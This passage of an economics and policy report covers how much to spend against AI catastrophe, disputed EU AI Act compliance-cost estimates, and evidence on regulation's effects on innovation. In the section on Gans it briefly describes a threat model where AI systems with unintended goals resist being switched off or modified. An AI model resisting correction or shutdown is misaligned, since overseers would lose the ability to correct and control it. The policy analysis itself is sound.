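An earlier paper by Jones, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), seems to point the other way. In it, he asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept if AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year. He later said he was surprised to find that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer.

Longer life matters so much because extra income loses value as people get richer, while extra years do not lose value in the same way. Under the 2025 paper's assumptions, someone with 40 years left to live would accept at most a 17% chance of immediate death in exchange for a tenfold rise in consumption, and at most 18% for unlimited consumption. The same person would accept up to 50% to double their remaining years to 80, even with no extra income. These limits assume the person cares only about their own life.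 Someone who also values future generations would accept much less risk for the same benefits.

The two papers are compatible because they concern different decisions. The 2024 paper compares having AI with not having it, while the 2025 paper assumes that developers will build it and estimates how much is worth spending to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Similarly, a patient may accept an operation with a 5% risk of death and still pay for a better surgeon. The benefits that justify accepting more risk in the first paper also justify spending more on safety in the second, because a catastrophe would destroy a longer and richer future.

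The 2024 paper and the 2025 model would conflict if delaying AI were the only way to reduce the risk. In the 2025 model, prevention costs only money and doesn't delay AI's benefits. If it did delay them, the calculation would have to subtract the income and years of life lost in the meantime, which the 2024 paper suggests could be large.

### Estimating the risk

There are no accident statistics for catastrophes that have never happened, so Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* relies mainly on published judgements of their likelihood. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of one such disaster within 100 years, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The paper defines a global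 catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, these estimates give each American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Unlike Jones's 1%, this 1% covers three dangers instead of one. Applying the same arithmetic to AI alone gives each American a risk of about 0.6% per decade. In Jones's model, that would still justify spending more than 8% of GDP a year.

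The AI estimate is the weakest of the three, and Shulman and Thornley call it the most speculative. Ord's 10% is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would then lead to existential catastrophe. Surveys are no more reliable. Shulman and Thornley note that machine-learning researchers in one earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. They also accept that the danger may be lower in this decade than in later ones, which would undermine the assumption of a constant rate.

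They reply that the estimates need not be accurate, since a precaution is often justified if the risk merely exceeds some low value. This is a good answer when people know what the precaution does. The biological measures they list include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, and safer laboratories. A government can buy all of these and has some idea how each would help. For AI, they call for cautious deployment and much more research on making systems follow human intentions. Nobody can yet say how much a given amount of that research would lower the risk, so a minimum estimate of the risk can't by itself show that the research is worth its price.

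Shulman and Thornley's main argument is that governments should base catastrophe policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than longtermism. Longtermists are philosophers who want governments to prevent extinction chiefly because it would stop an enormous number of future people from living. Shulman and Thornley object that many people reject this premise, and that acting on it could mean imposing extreme burdens on people alive now for a minuscule reduction in risk, which voters would not accept. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids both problems because it needs to count only people alive now, and governments already use it. Shulman and Thornley conclude that it would justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, and would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. Longtermists could still persuade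 the public to pay for extras that mainly benefit the future, such as refuges from which civilisation might recover.

Jones's simulations partly support this argument. Spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile in 65% of the runs that ignored future generations and in 84% of those that counted one future generation. Most of the case for spending therefore does not depend on counting future people. For anyone who thinks the risk is low or hard to reduce, however, counting them can determine whether a government should spend anything at all.

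### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates how much a policy would have to reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its cost. Analysts can use it when nobody knows how much the policy would actually reduce the risk. Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's 2003 guidance to federal agencies, recommended it for rules whose important benefits an agency cannot quantify. An agency can therefore make an official case for a rule against catastrophic AI risk without inventing a probability, though someone still has to judge whether the required reduction is realistic.

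Jackson and Frelinger apply this logic to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, an October 2025 report from RAND, an American policy research institute. They consider the conditions under which different ways of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks would justify their costs. The events they cover range from industrial accidents, through disasters like the attacks of September 11, 2001, to human extinction.

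The larger the disaster, the less a programme has to reduce its probability to justify the expense. Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion research programme. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people, a loss of $30 billion at $10 million per life. The programme would have to lower the chance of one such disaster by 33 percentage points to repay its cost. A reduction of one percentage point would be enough for a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a reduction of about three in a million would be enough for one that would kill all 340 million Americans.

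That last threshold is too low to be much of a test. Nobody could tell whether a research programme had lowered the risk of extinction by three in a million, and supporters of speeding AI up and of slowing it down could both claim that their policy would. Jones, for example, cites work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggesting that faster growth might reduce the total danger by shortening the period in which humanity is most exposed. A government choosing between these policies needs to know which reduces the risk more for each dollar, and which might increase it.

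The threshold also depends on whose lives the government counts. If a country of 5 million people counted only its own citizens, a $10 billion programme would have to lower the risk by two in 10,000 to be worth funding. That is almost 70 times the reduction the United States would need, although the programme would protect everyone on Earth. This is the free-riding problem, in which a small country could be right, from its own point of view, not to fund a programme that would be well worth the money for the world.

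Break-even analysis is more useful for smaller accidents that happen often enough to be counted. In a 2026 RAND paper, Jackson considers a future in which damaging but limited AI incidents occur fairly regularly. He recommends precautions such as capping the number of orders an AI agent can place in an hour and keeping manual ways to run infrastructure if its AI systems fail. A power company could estimate how many outages, and of what length, a manual fallback would have to shorten to justify its cost, then check after a few years whether it had done so.

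### From spending to rules

A calculation can justify spending on safety without justifying a safety requirement. Jones estimates how much a country should spend to reduce risk, but doesn't say who should receive the money. He also leaves the choice of policy open, mentioning a tax on AI chips to fund research as one possibility.

His valuation can still help judge a rule. In the baseline, a typical person's remaining life at the time of the possible catastrophe is worth about 120 years of consumption. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is therefore worth about 12% of one year's consumption, or roughly $6,700 per American. A rule that achieved that reduction would be worth having if its total cost per American stayed below this amount.

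Firms' compliance costs are unlikely to approach $6,700 per American, but the cost of delay might. Suppose that AI would raise everyone's consumption by 10%, and that a limit on release postponed this gain by two years. Each person would lose 20% of a year's consumption, so the rule would have to lower the risk by about 0.17 percentage points, a sixth of Jones's baseline risk, to break even. If AI would also have prevented deaths during those two years, the rule would have to lower the risk further. A duty to test models or publish safety plans could break even with a much smaller reduction in risk, provided that it changes what developers do.

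Gans writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is worth too much. If he is right about the first claim, Jones has left out the main cost of prevention, which is delay. The second claim is a prediction about governments and companies, and would not make Jones's arithmetic wrong even if it came true. Unlike Gans, Shulman and Thornley expect research on getting AI to follow human intentions to help, alongside more caution in deployment. If the research works, society can reduce some of the risk without waiting.

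Gans also doubts that the danger is real. In the argument he criticises, a superintelligent AI kills people because they threaten its existence. He replies that people would have no reason to threaten a system valuable to them, so the AI would have no reason to kill them unless it lost its economic value.

This addresses only one version of the danger. Shulman and Thornley describe AI systems that acquire goals their developers did not intend, and that would be less able to achieve those goals if people switched them off or modified them. Developers may well want to modify a valuable system because they intend to keep using it, so a system with unintended goals would have a motive to resist even if nobody wanted to destroy it. Gans considers misuse by malicious people a more serious concern than a hostile superintelligence. Jones's 1% estimate already includes misuse, such as using AI to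 design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, so a reader who agrees with Gans could lower the estimate but would not have to set it to zero.

A rule may also help where companies share networks, because a business might hesitate to protect itself if a less careful company could still pass a failure on to it. Jackson (2026) recalls this worry about infrastructure after the September 11 attacks and expects a similar problem with AI.

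## Estimates of what AI safety rules cost developers

Some of the most detailed estimates of what AI safety rules cost developers come from the European Commission, which published an impact assessment, an official estimate of a rule's costs and benefits, with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. That draft put most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as grading students or running critical infrastructure. It had no special duties for the general-purpose models that frontier developers train, so the estimates are only an indirect guide to what frontier rules cost. They do show how much a cost estimate depends on what the estimator counts.

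### The cost of one system

The Commission took its basic figures from a study it had ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks a company would have to do to meet each of five requirements, estimated the minutes each task would take, and priced the time at €32 an hour. Informing users about the system, for example, would take 6,800 minutes and cost €3,627. For some requirements they added the cost of purchases and extra staff, such as €5,000 for security testing.

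The five requirements together cost €29,277, or 17% of the system's development cost. The European Commission started from the same figures but arrived at a much lower estimate.

| Requirement | Cost per system | How the Commission treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, because the system's user pays |
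| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out for companies that already follow good practice |
| Total | €29,277 | Around €10,000 |

The Commission then subtracted another third for work that companies would do even without a law. This left €6,000 to €7,000 per system, which it described as 4% to 5% of the €170,000 development cost, although €7,000 is only 4.1%.

Both omissions make the rule look cheaper than it is. Human oversight costs society the same whether the developer or the customer pays for it. The deduction for existing practice also seems to count some of the same work twice. Renda and colleagues estimated that existing practice and learning would lower the cost of all five requirements by about 36% by 2025. The Commission removed the most expensive requirement because good companies already meet it, then applied a similar discount to the remaining requirements.

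The 36% figure is partly an assumption. Renda and colleagues assumed that existing practice could save a company at most half the cost. They assigned that maximum to the IT industry and ranked other sectors by how heavily they use data, reasoning that data-intensive businesses are better prepared.

### One unit cost, two headlines

To estimate the cost across the whole economy, Renda and colleagues divided forecasts of AI investment in the EU by €170,000 to get a number of systems. The higher forecast for 2025, €66 billion, is equivalent to about 390,000 systems. At €29,277 each, compliance would cost €11.4 billion that year if the law covered every system. Renda and colleagues assumed that it would cover 10%. That assumption and the discount for existing practice reduced the 2025 cost to €726 million, or to €347 million under the lower forecast.

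Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. Adding up Renda and colleagues' yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 can produce such a total.

| What the total includes, 2021 to 2025 | Higher investment forecast | Lower investment forecast |
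|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, with no discount | €31.3 billion | €13.6 billion |
| All AI systems, less existing practice | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| 10% of AI systems, less existing practice | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written by the researchers behind the original study, objects that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems and that a company bears the full 17% only if it meets none of the requirements already. The first point matters far more, because counting only high-risk systems lowers the higher total by nine tenths, while excluding the cost of what companies already do lowers it by about a quarter.

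Mueller argued that sectors making up 35% of the economy were high-risk. CEPS correctly replied that the draft law covered only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for instance, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted. But nobody knew whether 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, which would put the five-year cost between €1.2 billion and €3.6 billion under the higher forecast. Even a 35% share would give a total of about €8.5 billion.

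If companies have fixed budgets, spending €29,277 of every €170,000 on compliance leaves them 17% less for development. The predicted fall in investment is then mostly the same money as the compliance cost, and adding the two together counts it twice. Investment could fall further if the rules make projects unprofitable. According to ITIF's summary of the same title (2021), the €31 billion excludes deterred investment in start-ups, slower adoption of digital technology and the departure of entrepreneurs, because the Center considered these impossible to quantify.

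Estimates for small companies were also disputed. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, warned that a typical small or mid-sized business using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS thinks this figure adds together two of its own estimates, up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (the internal procedures a company uses to check its products) and €71,400 to maintain it for a year. A company with no such system could pay that much in the first year if it faced the highest estimate, but such a company is hardly typical. Renda and colleagues also report one expert's estimate of €80,000 to €160,000 for an organisation with 100 employees.

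The Commission expected the rules for high-risk systems to cost developers between €100 million and €500 million in total in 2025, plus around €100 million for outside verification. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticise both the Commission's analysis and the Center's, and call the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist". CEPS also had an interest in the dispute because it was defending its own work.

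### Costs that are hard to count

Renda and colleagues left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which depend on a company's size and in-house expertise. They also focused on recurring costs, because they thought it almost futile to estimate the one-off cost of adapting to rules whose details were undecided. Both omissions matter most for small companies, which are more likely to hire outside lawyers and to lack a quality management system.

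The estimate for testing was also weak. Renda and colleagues found that testing in comparable industries cost between €100 and €1 million, with an average of €10,000, but experts told them this average might be too low for AI because there were no common testing procedures. Qualified independent testing bodies were extremely scarce, and waiting months for a test can make it expensive for a company even when the fee is low.

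Other considerations lower the estimate. The Commission noted that AI is often part of a machine or other hardware, so the compliance cost is a smaller share of the whole product's cost. It also expected companies making high-risk systems to take above-average care even without the law.

Totals of this kind also grow with the industry, so a larger total may only mean that more companies are building AI. The higher forecast of AI investment in 2025 is twice the lower one, and so is the corresponding compliance total, although the cost per system is the same in both. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is more than four times Renda and colleagues' highest estimate for high-risk systems in the EU in 2025. Without knowing which companies and duties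 DIGITALEUROPE includes, readers cannot tell whether compliance has become more expensive or the estimate covers more of them.

### Savings from loosening the Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They were part of a wider package that the Commission expected to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (European Commission, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025). The Commission estimated that the AI amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year, according to Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

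Of the estimated €429.5 million in savings, €222.75 million would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The Commission and national governments would promote such training instead. Postponing the rules for high-risk systems would save between €68 million and €204 million, and extending the simpler regime for small firms to somewhat larger ones would save €2.5 million. The total includes the top of the range for the postponement, and using the bottom would reduce it to about €293 million. The savings from postponement would end once the rules applied.

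The figure excludes any benefits the duties would have had. On a break-even analysis, the training duty would be worth keeping if it prevented at least €222.75 million of harm a year. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of the proposal because it considered the amendments technical. A study for a parliamentary committee, Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, distinguishes administrative simplification from more substantive changes to safeguards. Removing a duplicate form and removing a useful precaution both save money, but only the second reduces protection.

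The saving is also surprisingly large compared with the 2021 estimates, close to the upper limit of what the Commission then expected high-risk systems to cost developers in total. This is partly because the five requirements costed in 2021 did not include a general duty to train staff. But according to Niestadt, the Commission has also acknowledged that several of its original cost estimates may have been too low. Compliance was more burdensome than it had anticipated because governments were late in appointing authorities and the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready.

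### How accurate cost forecasts have been

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers a rough comparison. Renda and colleagues cite a 2013 forecast that it would raise an average small or mid-sized firm's yearly costs by about €3,000 to €7,200. In a 2019 survey cited by the Commission, 40% of such firms said they had spent more than €10,000 on compliance in the first year, including 16% that had spent more than €50,000. The forecast looks low, though first-year spending includes one-off work that the yearly forecast may leave out.

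The cost is uncertain even after firms have complied. Renda and colleagues cite one report in which 74% of small and mid-sized firms had spent more than $100,000, and a survey in Dublin in which nine in ten had spent €5,000. Companies count different things as compliance, and those that found it expensive may be more likely to answer a survey about its cost.

Research on older rules suggests that official forecasts overestimate costs more often than they underestimate them. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, many of them American environmental and workplace-safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. Forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were much better. For the American environmental and workplace rules,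 they were too low about as often as they were too high.

Harrington and colleagues attribute most of the error in the totals to misjudging how much the rules would change what companies did. Some companies had already done what the rule required, and others did not comply. Likewise, both sides in the EU dispute used the same unit cost but disagreed about how many systems it applied to. If a rule costs less than expected because companies ignore it or had already taken the precaution, its benefits will also be smaller than expected.

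These older rules are a limited guide to what AI safety rules would cost. A factory owner can get a quote for installing a filter, but nobody can quote a price for making a frontier model reliably safe, because developers do not yet know how to do it. Cost forecasts may therefore be fairly accurate for rules that require developers to publish or report something, but close to guesswork for rules that require a particular level of safety.

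### Frontier developers and revenue thresholds

Compliance costs take up a larger share of a small company's output. By the Commission's figures, the average small or mid-sized European firm produces €174,000 of value a year, so €7,000 for one high-risk system's compliance is 4% of its output. For the average large firm, which produces €71.6 million, the same amount is about 0.01%. The Commission still decided against exempting small firms, because their software can reach millions of people. It offered them help instead, such as free advice and test programmes supervised by the authorities.

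American lawmakers have more often used exemptions, including the $500 million revenue thresholds in California's SB 53 and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Like the high-risk category in Europe, these thresholds keep most companies out of the cost calculation. Europe exempts low-risk uses by companies of any size, while California exempts small companies from its main duties.

Suppose a frontier developer with $20 billion in annual revenue employs 50 people full-time on compliance at $400,000 a year each and spends $10 million a year on outside audits. Compliance would cost $30 million a year, or 0.15% of revenue. Ten times that amount would be 1.5%. These figures are invented, but the duties would have to cost far more to seriously burden a company of that size.

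Frontier developers can also spread compliance costs over an unusually large number of customers. The Commission noted that AI companies often build a separate product for each customer and may have to repeat the compliance work each time. A frontier developer trains a few models and sells access to each one to many customers, so one set of tests and documents per model can cover all of that model's customers.

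A company that has just passed the threshold, with revenue of $500 million, would spend 6% of its revenue on the same $30 million programme. If its profit before this expense was 20% of revenue, compliance would take 30% of that profit, and the company would need another $150 million in sales at the same margin to make up the loss. A company approaching the threshold might therefore prefer to stay below it for a while. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as revenue grows, but this would make the law more complicated.

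Revenue measures what a company can afford better than it measures how dangerous its models are. A well-funded developer could train a highly capable model before selling anything, so it may be more useful to compare its compliance costs with the cost of building the model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which deals with general-purpose models, expresses compliance costs as a percentage of total investment.

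### The cost of delay

None of these estimates includes the cost of delaying a model's release, which could easily exceed a frontier developer's compliance costs. If a new model would add $6 billion a year to a company's revenue, a one-month delay postpones $500 million of sales, more than 16 times the $30 million in the example above.

Some of those sales are only postponed, since customers may keep paying for the older model and buy the new one a month later. The developer loses more if they switch to a competitor in the meantime, but the competitor gains that money, so it is not a loss to the economy as a whole. Users go without the new model's benefits for the month. Many requirements cause no delay, because a developer can, for example, run a two-week test while it prepares the launch.

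The closest real-world evidence is from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work on advanced models over safety concerns, including training and, in OpenAI's case, a planned release. A company that pauses voluntarily presumably expects to lose less by waiting than by going ahead, so it is hard to argue that any delay is ruinous. But the pauses do not show how much money the companies lost or what their customers went without. The companies could also choose which work to stop and when to resume, which a regulator's order would not allow. A compulsory pause might cost a company much more if its competitors could continue.

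The Cato Institute is concerned with a larger loss that estimates of compliance costs cannot include, because they cover only products that companies build. If a company decides not to start a project because of a rule, there is no compliance cost to count, and the people who would have benefited never learn what they missed. Officials may therefore be too cautious, since the public will blame them for an accident but not for a medicine that nobody discovered.

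Even a small slowdown in a technology that affects the whole economy is expensive. If safety rules reduced growth in a $30 trillion economy by a tenth of a percentage point a year for ten years, output would end up about 1% lower. That would be a loss of at least $300 billion a year, far more than compliance costs of a few hundred million dollars. The loss would continue after the rules were repealed unless the economy later caught up.

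A rule with a low compliance bill could still be expensive if it slowed economic growth. But the assumed slowdown, a tenth of a percentage point, is too small to identify reliably in growth statistics, so anyone making this argument has to explain how a particular duty would cause it. A limit on release could do so by keeping a useful model off the market for months. It is hard to see how a published safety plan that costs a developer 0.15% of its revenue would have the same effect, unless the developer responded by cancelling or postponing models.

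## Observed effects of regulation on innovation, trust and adoption

To measure a rule's effects, economists compare firms that faced it with similar firms that did not. The second group shows roughly what would have happened without the rule, so a study's reliability depends on how well the two groups match. Most studies cited in debates about AI concern privacy, labour or drug laws, and few put a value on the harm those laws prevented.

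### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The GDPR took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2%.

The loss of new apps matters to consumers because it included apps that would have become popular. Developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues therefore estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. Their estimate leaves out the value of the extra privacy.

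The main weakness is the lack of a good comparison group. The GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' personal data, wherever the developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues could find hardly any apps the law didn't cover and had to compare the periods before and after it. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), from the University of Oxford, argues against their finding that Google was carrying out its first large purge of outdated apps at the time. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, so it had no such backlog, and the number of apps in its store fell by about a tenth after the GDPR, much as it had before.

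This objection is strong against the claim about apps that disappeared but weaker against the claim about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that entry also fell by half in Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. Entry had begun to fall in both stores before the law applied, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or because the boom in apps was ending anyway. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. Those answers suggest a real effect, though the survey missed developers who had already given up.

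Even the finding about new apps is a poor guide to how safety requirements would affect frontier developers. Before the GDPR, about 200,000 apps entered the Play Store each quarter, and many earned so little that a small compliance cost could make them unprofitable. The law also restricted the use of personal data for targeted advertising when advertising brought in two thirds of app revenue. Requiring frontier developers to test their models for dangerous abilities doesn't take away their main source of income.

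### Venture investment

Studies of venture capital have a better comparison group, since investors also fund start-ups outside Europe. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares European deals with American ones before and after the law took effect. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, adds a comparison with the rest of the world. It reports that European ventures raised less money in fewer deals than ventures elsewhere, relative to before the law, and that the effect was strongest for newer companies and those that handle data or sell to consumers. Little changed when the EU adopted the law in 2016, and most of the effect came when it began to apply, which makes it more likely that the GDPR was the cause.

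The size of the effect varies between versions of the paper. According to ITIF (2018), an American technology think tank, the first version found 18% fewer deals. A PR Newswire press release on another version gives 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal, which together would cut total investment by about half. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reports that the published paper found a 36% drop in investment.

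ITIF announced that venture investment in EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent". But the studies measure a gap between Europe and other places, which can open without any fall in Europe if investment elsewhere grows faster. The gap can also exaggerate Europe's loss. For example, if Europe and the United States each have 100 deals and the law leads investors to move ten from Europe to the United States, Europe then has 90 and the United States 110. The gap is 20 deals, although Europe has lost only ten and the worldwide total is unchanged.

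American investors seem to have pulled back from European start-ups after the GDPR. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. This design removes the effect of any shock that hit all European start-ups equally. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds that had American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also led fewer rounds. The paper explains that foreign investors help to evaluate young companies and organise their funding, so Europe may have lost expertise as well as money.

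Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European crypto start-ups with similar firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore, and estimate that the EU's regulation of crypto-assets raised quarterly venture funding by 7% to 9%. All of the significant increase went to later-stage companies, and early-stage funding did not change. The result fits the argument that clear rules give investors predictability, at least for established firms. But crypto markets were turbulent between 2021 and 2025, and the comparison is valid only if nothing else affected firms in one place and not the others.

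### Firms just below a threshold

In France, labour regulations become much more burdensome once a company has 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to study whether regulation discourages firms from developing new technology, which they measured by patents. According to ITIF (2021), their data cover more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007.

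Firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate. They also increased innovation less than other firms did when demand for their products rose. Aghion and colleagues used an economic model to estimate the national effect. The working paper estimates that the rules reduced innovation by 5.4% and caused consumers a loss equivalent to 2.2% of their consumption. IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*, a summary of the published article, gives a 5.7% reduction in innovation. The behaviour near the threshold is well documented, but the national estimate is less certain because it depends on the model. It also leaves out any gains to French workers from the rules.

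This is the best evidence that a company might hold back its growth to stay under a revenue threshold like the $500 million in California's SB 53. But Aghion and colleagues find the negative effect only for incremental patents, which improve existing technology. In their brief for the Cato Institute, they explain that a firm willing to cross the threshold will want a breakthrough big enough to take it well past 50 employees. By the same reasoning, a company with $450 million in revenue might put off a minor product to avoid SB 53's main duties, but would be very unlikely to abandon a model that could bring in billions.

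### Drugs that needed approval

American drug law is a closer precedent for limiting release. From 1962, companies had to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it, not just that it was safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that this change had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. He concluded that patients lost more from having fewer new drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

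Peltzman compared the number of new drugs with a projection of how many companies would have introduced under the old law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain instead. They found that the number of new drugs produced for the money spent on research fell in both countries, but fell more steeply in the United States. Peltzman had therefore blamed the law for part of a decline that was happening anyway, though the law probably made it worse.

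Counting new drugs also gives little information about rare disasters. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, reached the market in many countries around 1960. US officials kept it off the American market under the older safety law. A study covering years without such a case would capture the drawbacks of drug review and almost none of the benefit. The same problem would affect any study of a rule against catastrophic AI risk, since the rule's main benefit is the absence of a catastrophe.

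### Whether rules can encourage innovation

The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed rules can prompt firms to innovate enough to offset some or all of the cost of complying. In the weak version of this Porter hypothesis, regulation leads to some innovation, while in the strong version it also makes firms more competitive. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, report that earlier research gives the weak version some support and that the strong version remains contested. Most of the examples they cite come from environmental policy, where carbon pricing has shifted patents from combustion engines towards cleaner technology.

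Tomić and Dragičević looked for similar effects by comparing patent applications before and after three EU policies. "International" patents in the table have applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three countries. The researchers treat international status as a sign of quality.

| Policy and technology | Growth in EU patents | Growth in US patents | EU, international only | US, international only |
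|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, privacy | 22.6% | 47.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green Deal, climate technology | 20.2% | 3.2% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| AI Act, core AI methods | 97.9% | 78.6% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

European patenting grew in every case, so none of the three policies stopped it, but it is much harder to tell whether they helped. The AI Act row compares 2016 to 2020 with 2021 alone, when the Commission had only proposed the law and no company yet had to comply. AI patents also grew by 102.3% in the rest of the world, faster than in the EU. The Green Deal and the AI Act came with large public investment, including €43 billion for the chip industry, and Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they cannot separate its effect from that of the rules.

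The GDPR had no such funding, so it is the cleanest test of the three. Europe did worse than the United States when all privacy patents were counted, but better when only international ones were. Counting only international patents may favour Europe, because a French and a German company working together count as international while partners in California and Texas do not. Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with an average of the United States and Japan, weighted to match the EU's earlier record. After the GDPR, privacy's share of patents was 4.6 percentage points lower in the EU than in this comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant.

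Europe spends a smaller share of GDP on research and development than the United States. In a statistical breakdown covering 33 countries, strict regulation accounted for about 2% of this gap, with a margin of error that included zero. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each accounted for between a third and a half. In 2024, the legal scholar Anu Bradford similarly attributed Europe's lag in technology to causes such as shallow capital markets, a fragmented single market and harsh bankruptcy laws.

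The 2% figure should not settle the argument about AI, because it relies on an OECD index of product market regulation that mainly measures barriers to competition and would barely register a duty to test AI models. The shares also overlap and add up to more than 150%, so they cannot be read as each cause's separate contribution to the gap. Still, the breakdown and Bradford's argument make it hard to maintain that Europe would catch up just by repealing its digital laws. They do not show that a particular law was harmless, since a law can do damage even when other problems matter more.

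### Model releases under the AI Act

Several researchers have looked for effects of the EU's AI Act itself. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI found that, relative to the US release, the companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK (Euronews, 2026). Regulation was the main cause in 56 of these 68 cases. In one case, Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans to use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's website.

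According to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026), the GDPR caused most of those regulatory delays. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The British figure fits this explanation, because the UK kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but has no AI Act. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026, after GovAI's data end. The researchers also relied on public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a delay that has several causes.

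The delays that consumers notice may be unrelated to safety. Apple postponed its Siri AI in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms (Markeviciute, 2026). A survey by ACT, a trade association, found that six in ten technology start-ups and small firms in the EU and UK had faced delayed access to frontier models. This is compatible with GovAI's 11%, since one late model can affect thousands of firms. But neither the Siri delay nor the survey shows how burdensome safety testing is, and opponents of AI safety rules who cite them are relying on evidence about other laws.

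Outside the largest companies, the Act has left few visible traces. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face about a month after fines became possible and found that 1,394 of more than 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications mentioned the Act. Most mentions were brief statements that the publisher complied or that users were responsible for complying, with little about how. The clearest sign of a drawback was a notice withdrawing two old image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the Act and partly to tidy up the model range.

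The Act may have had an effect despite the silence about it on Hugging Face, because firms may handle legal matters elsewhere. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many publishers assume, perhaps wrongly, that an exemption for open-source models covers them. If so, the Act has changed little of what these publishers do, so it has cost them little and has not made their models safer.

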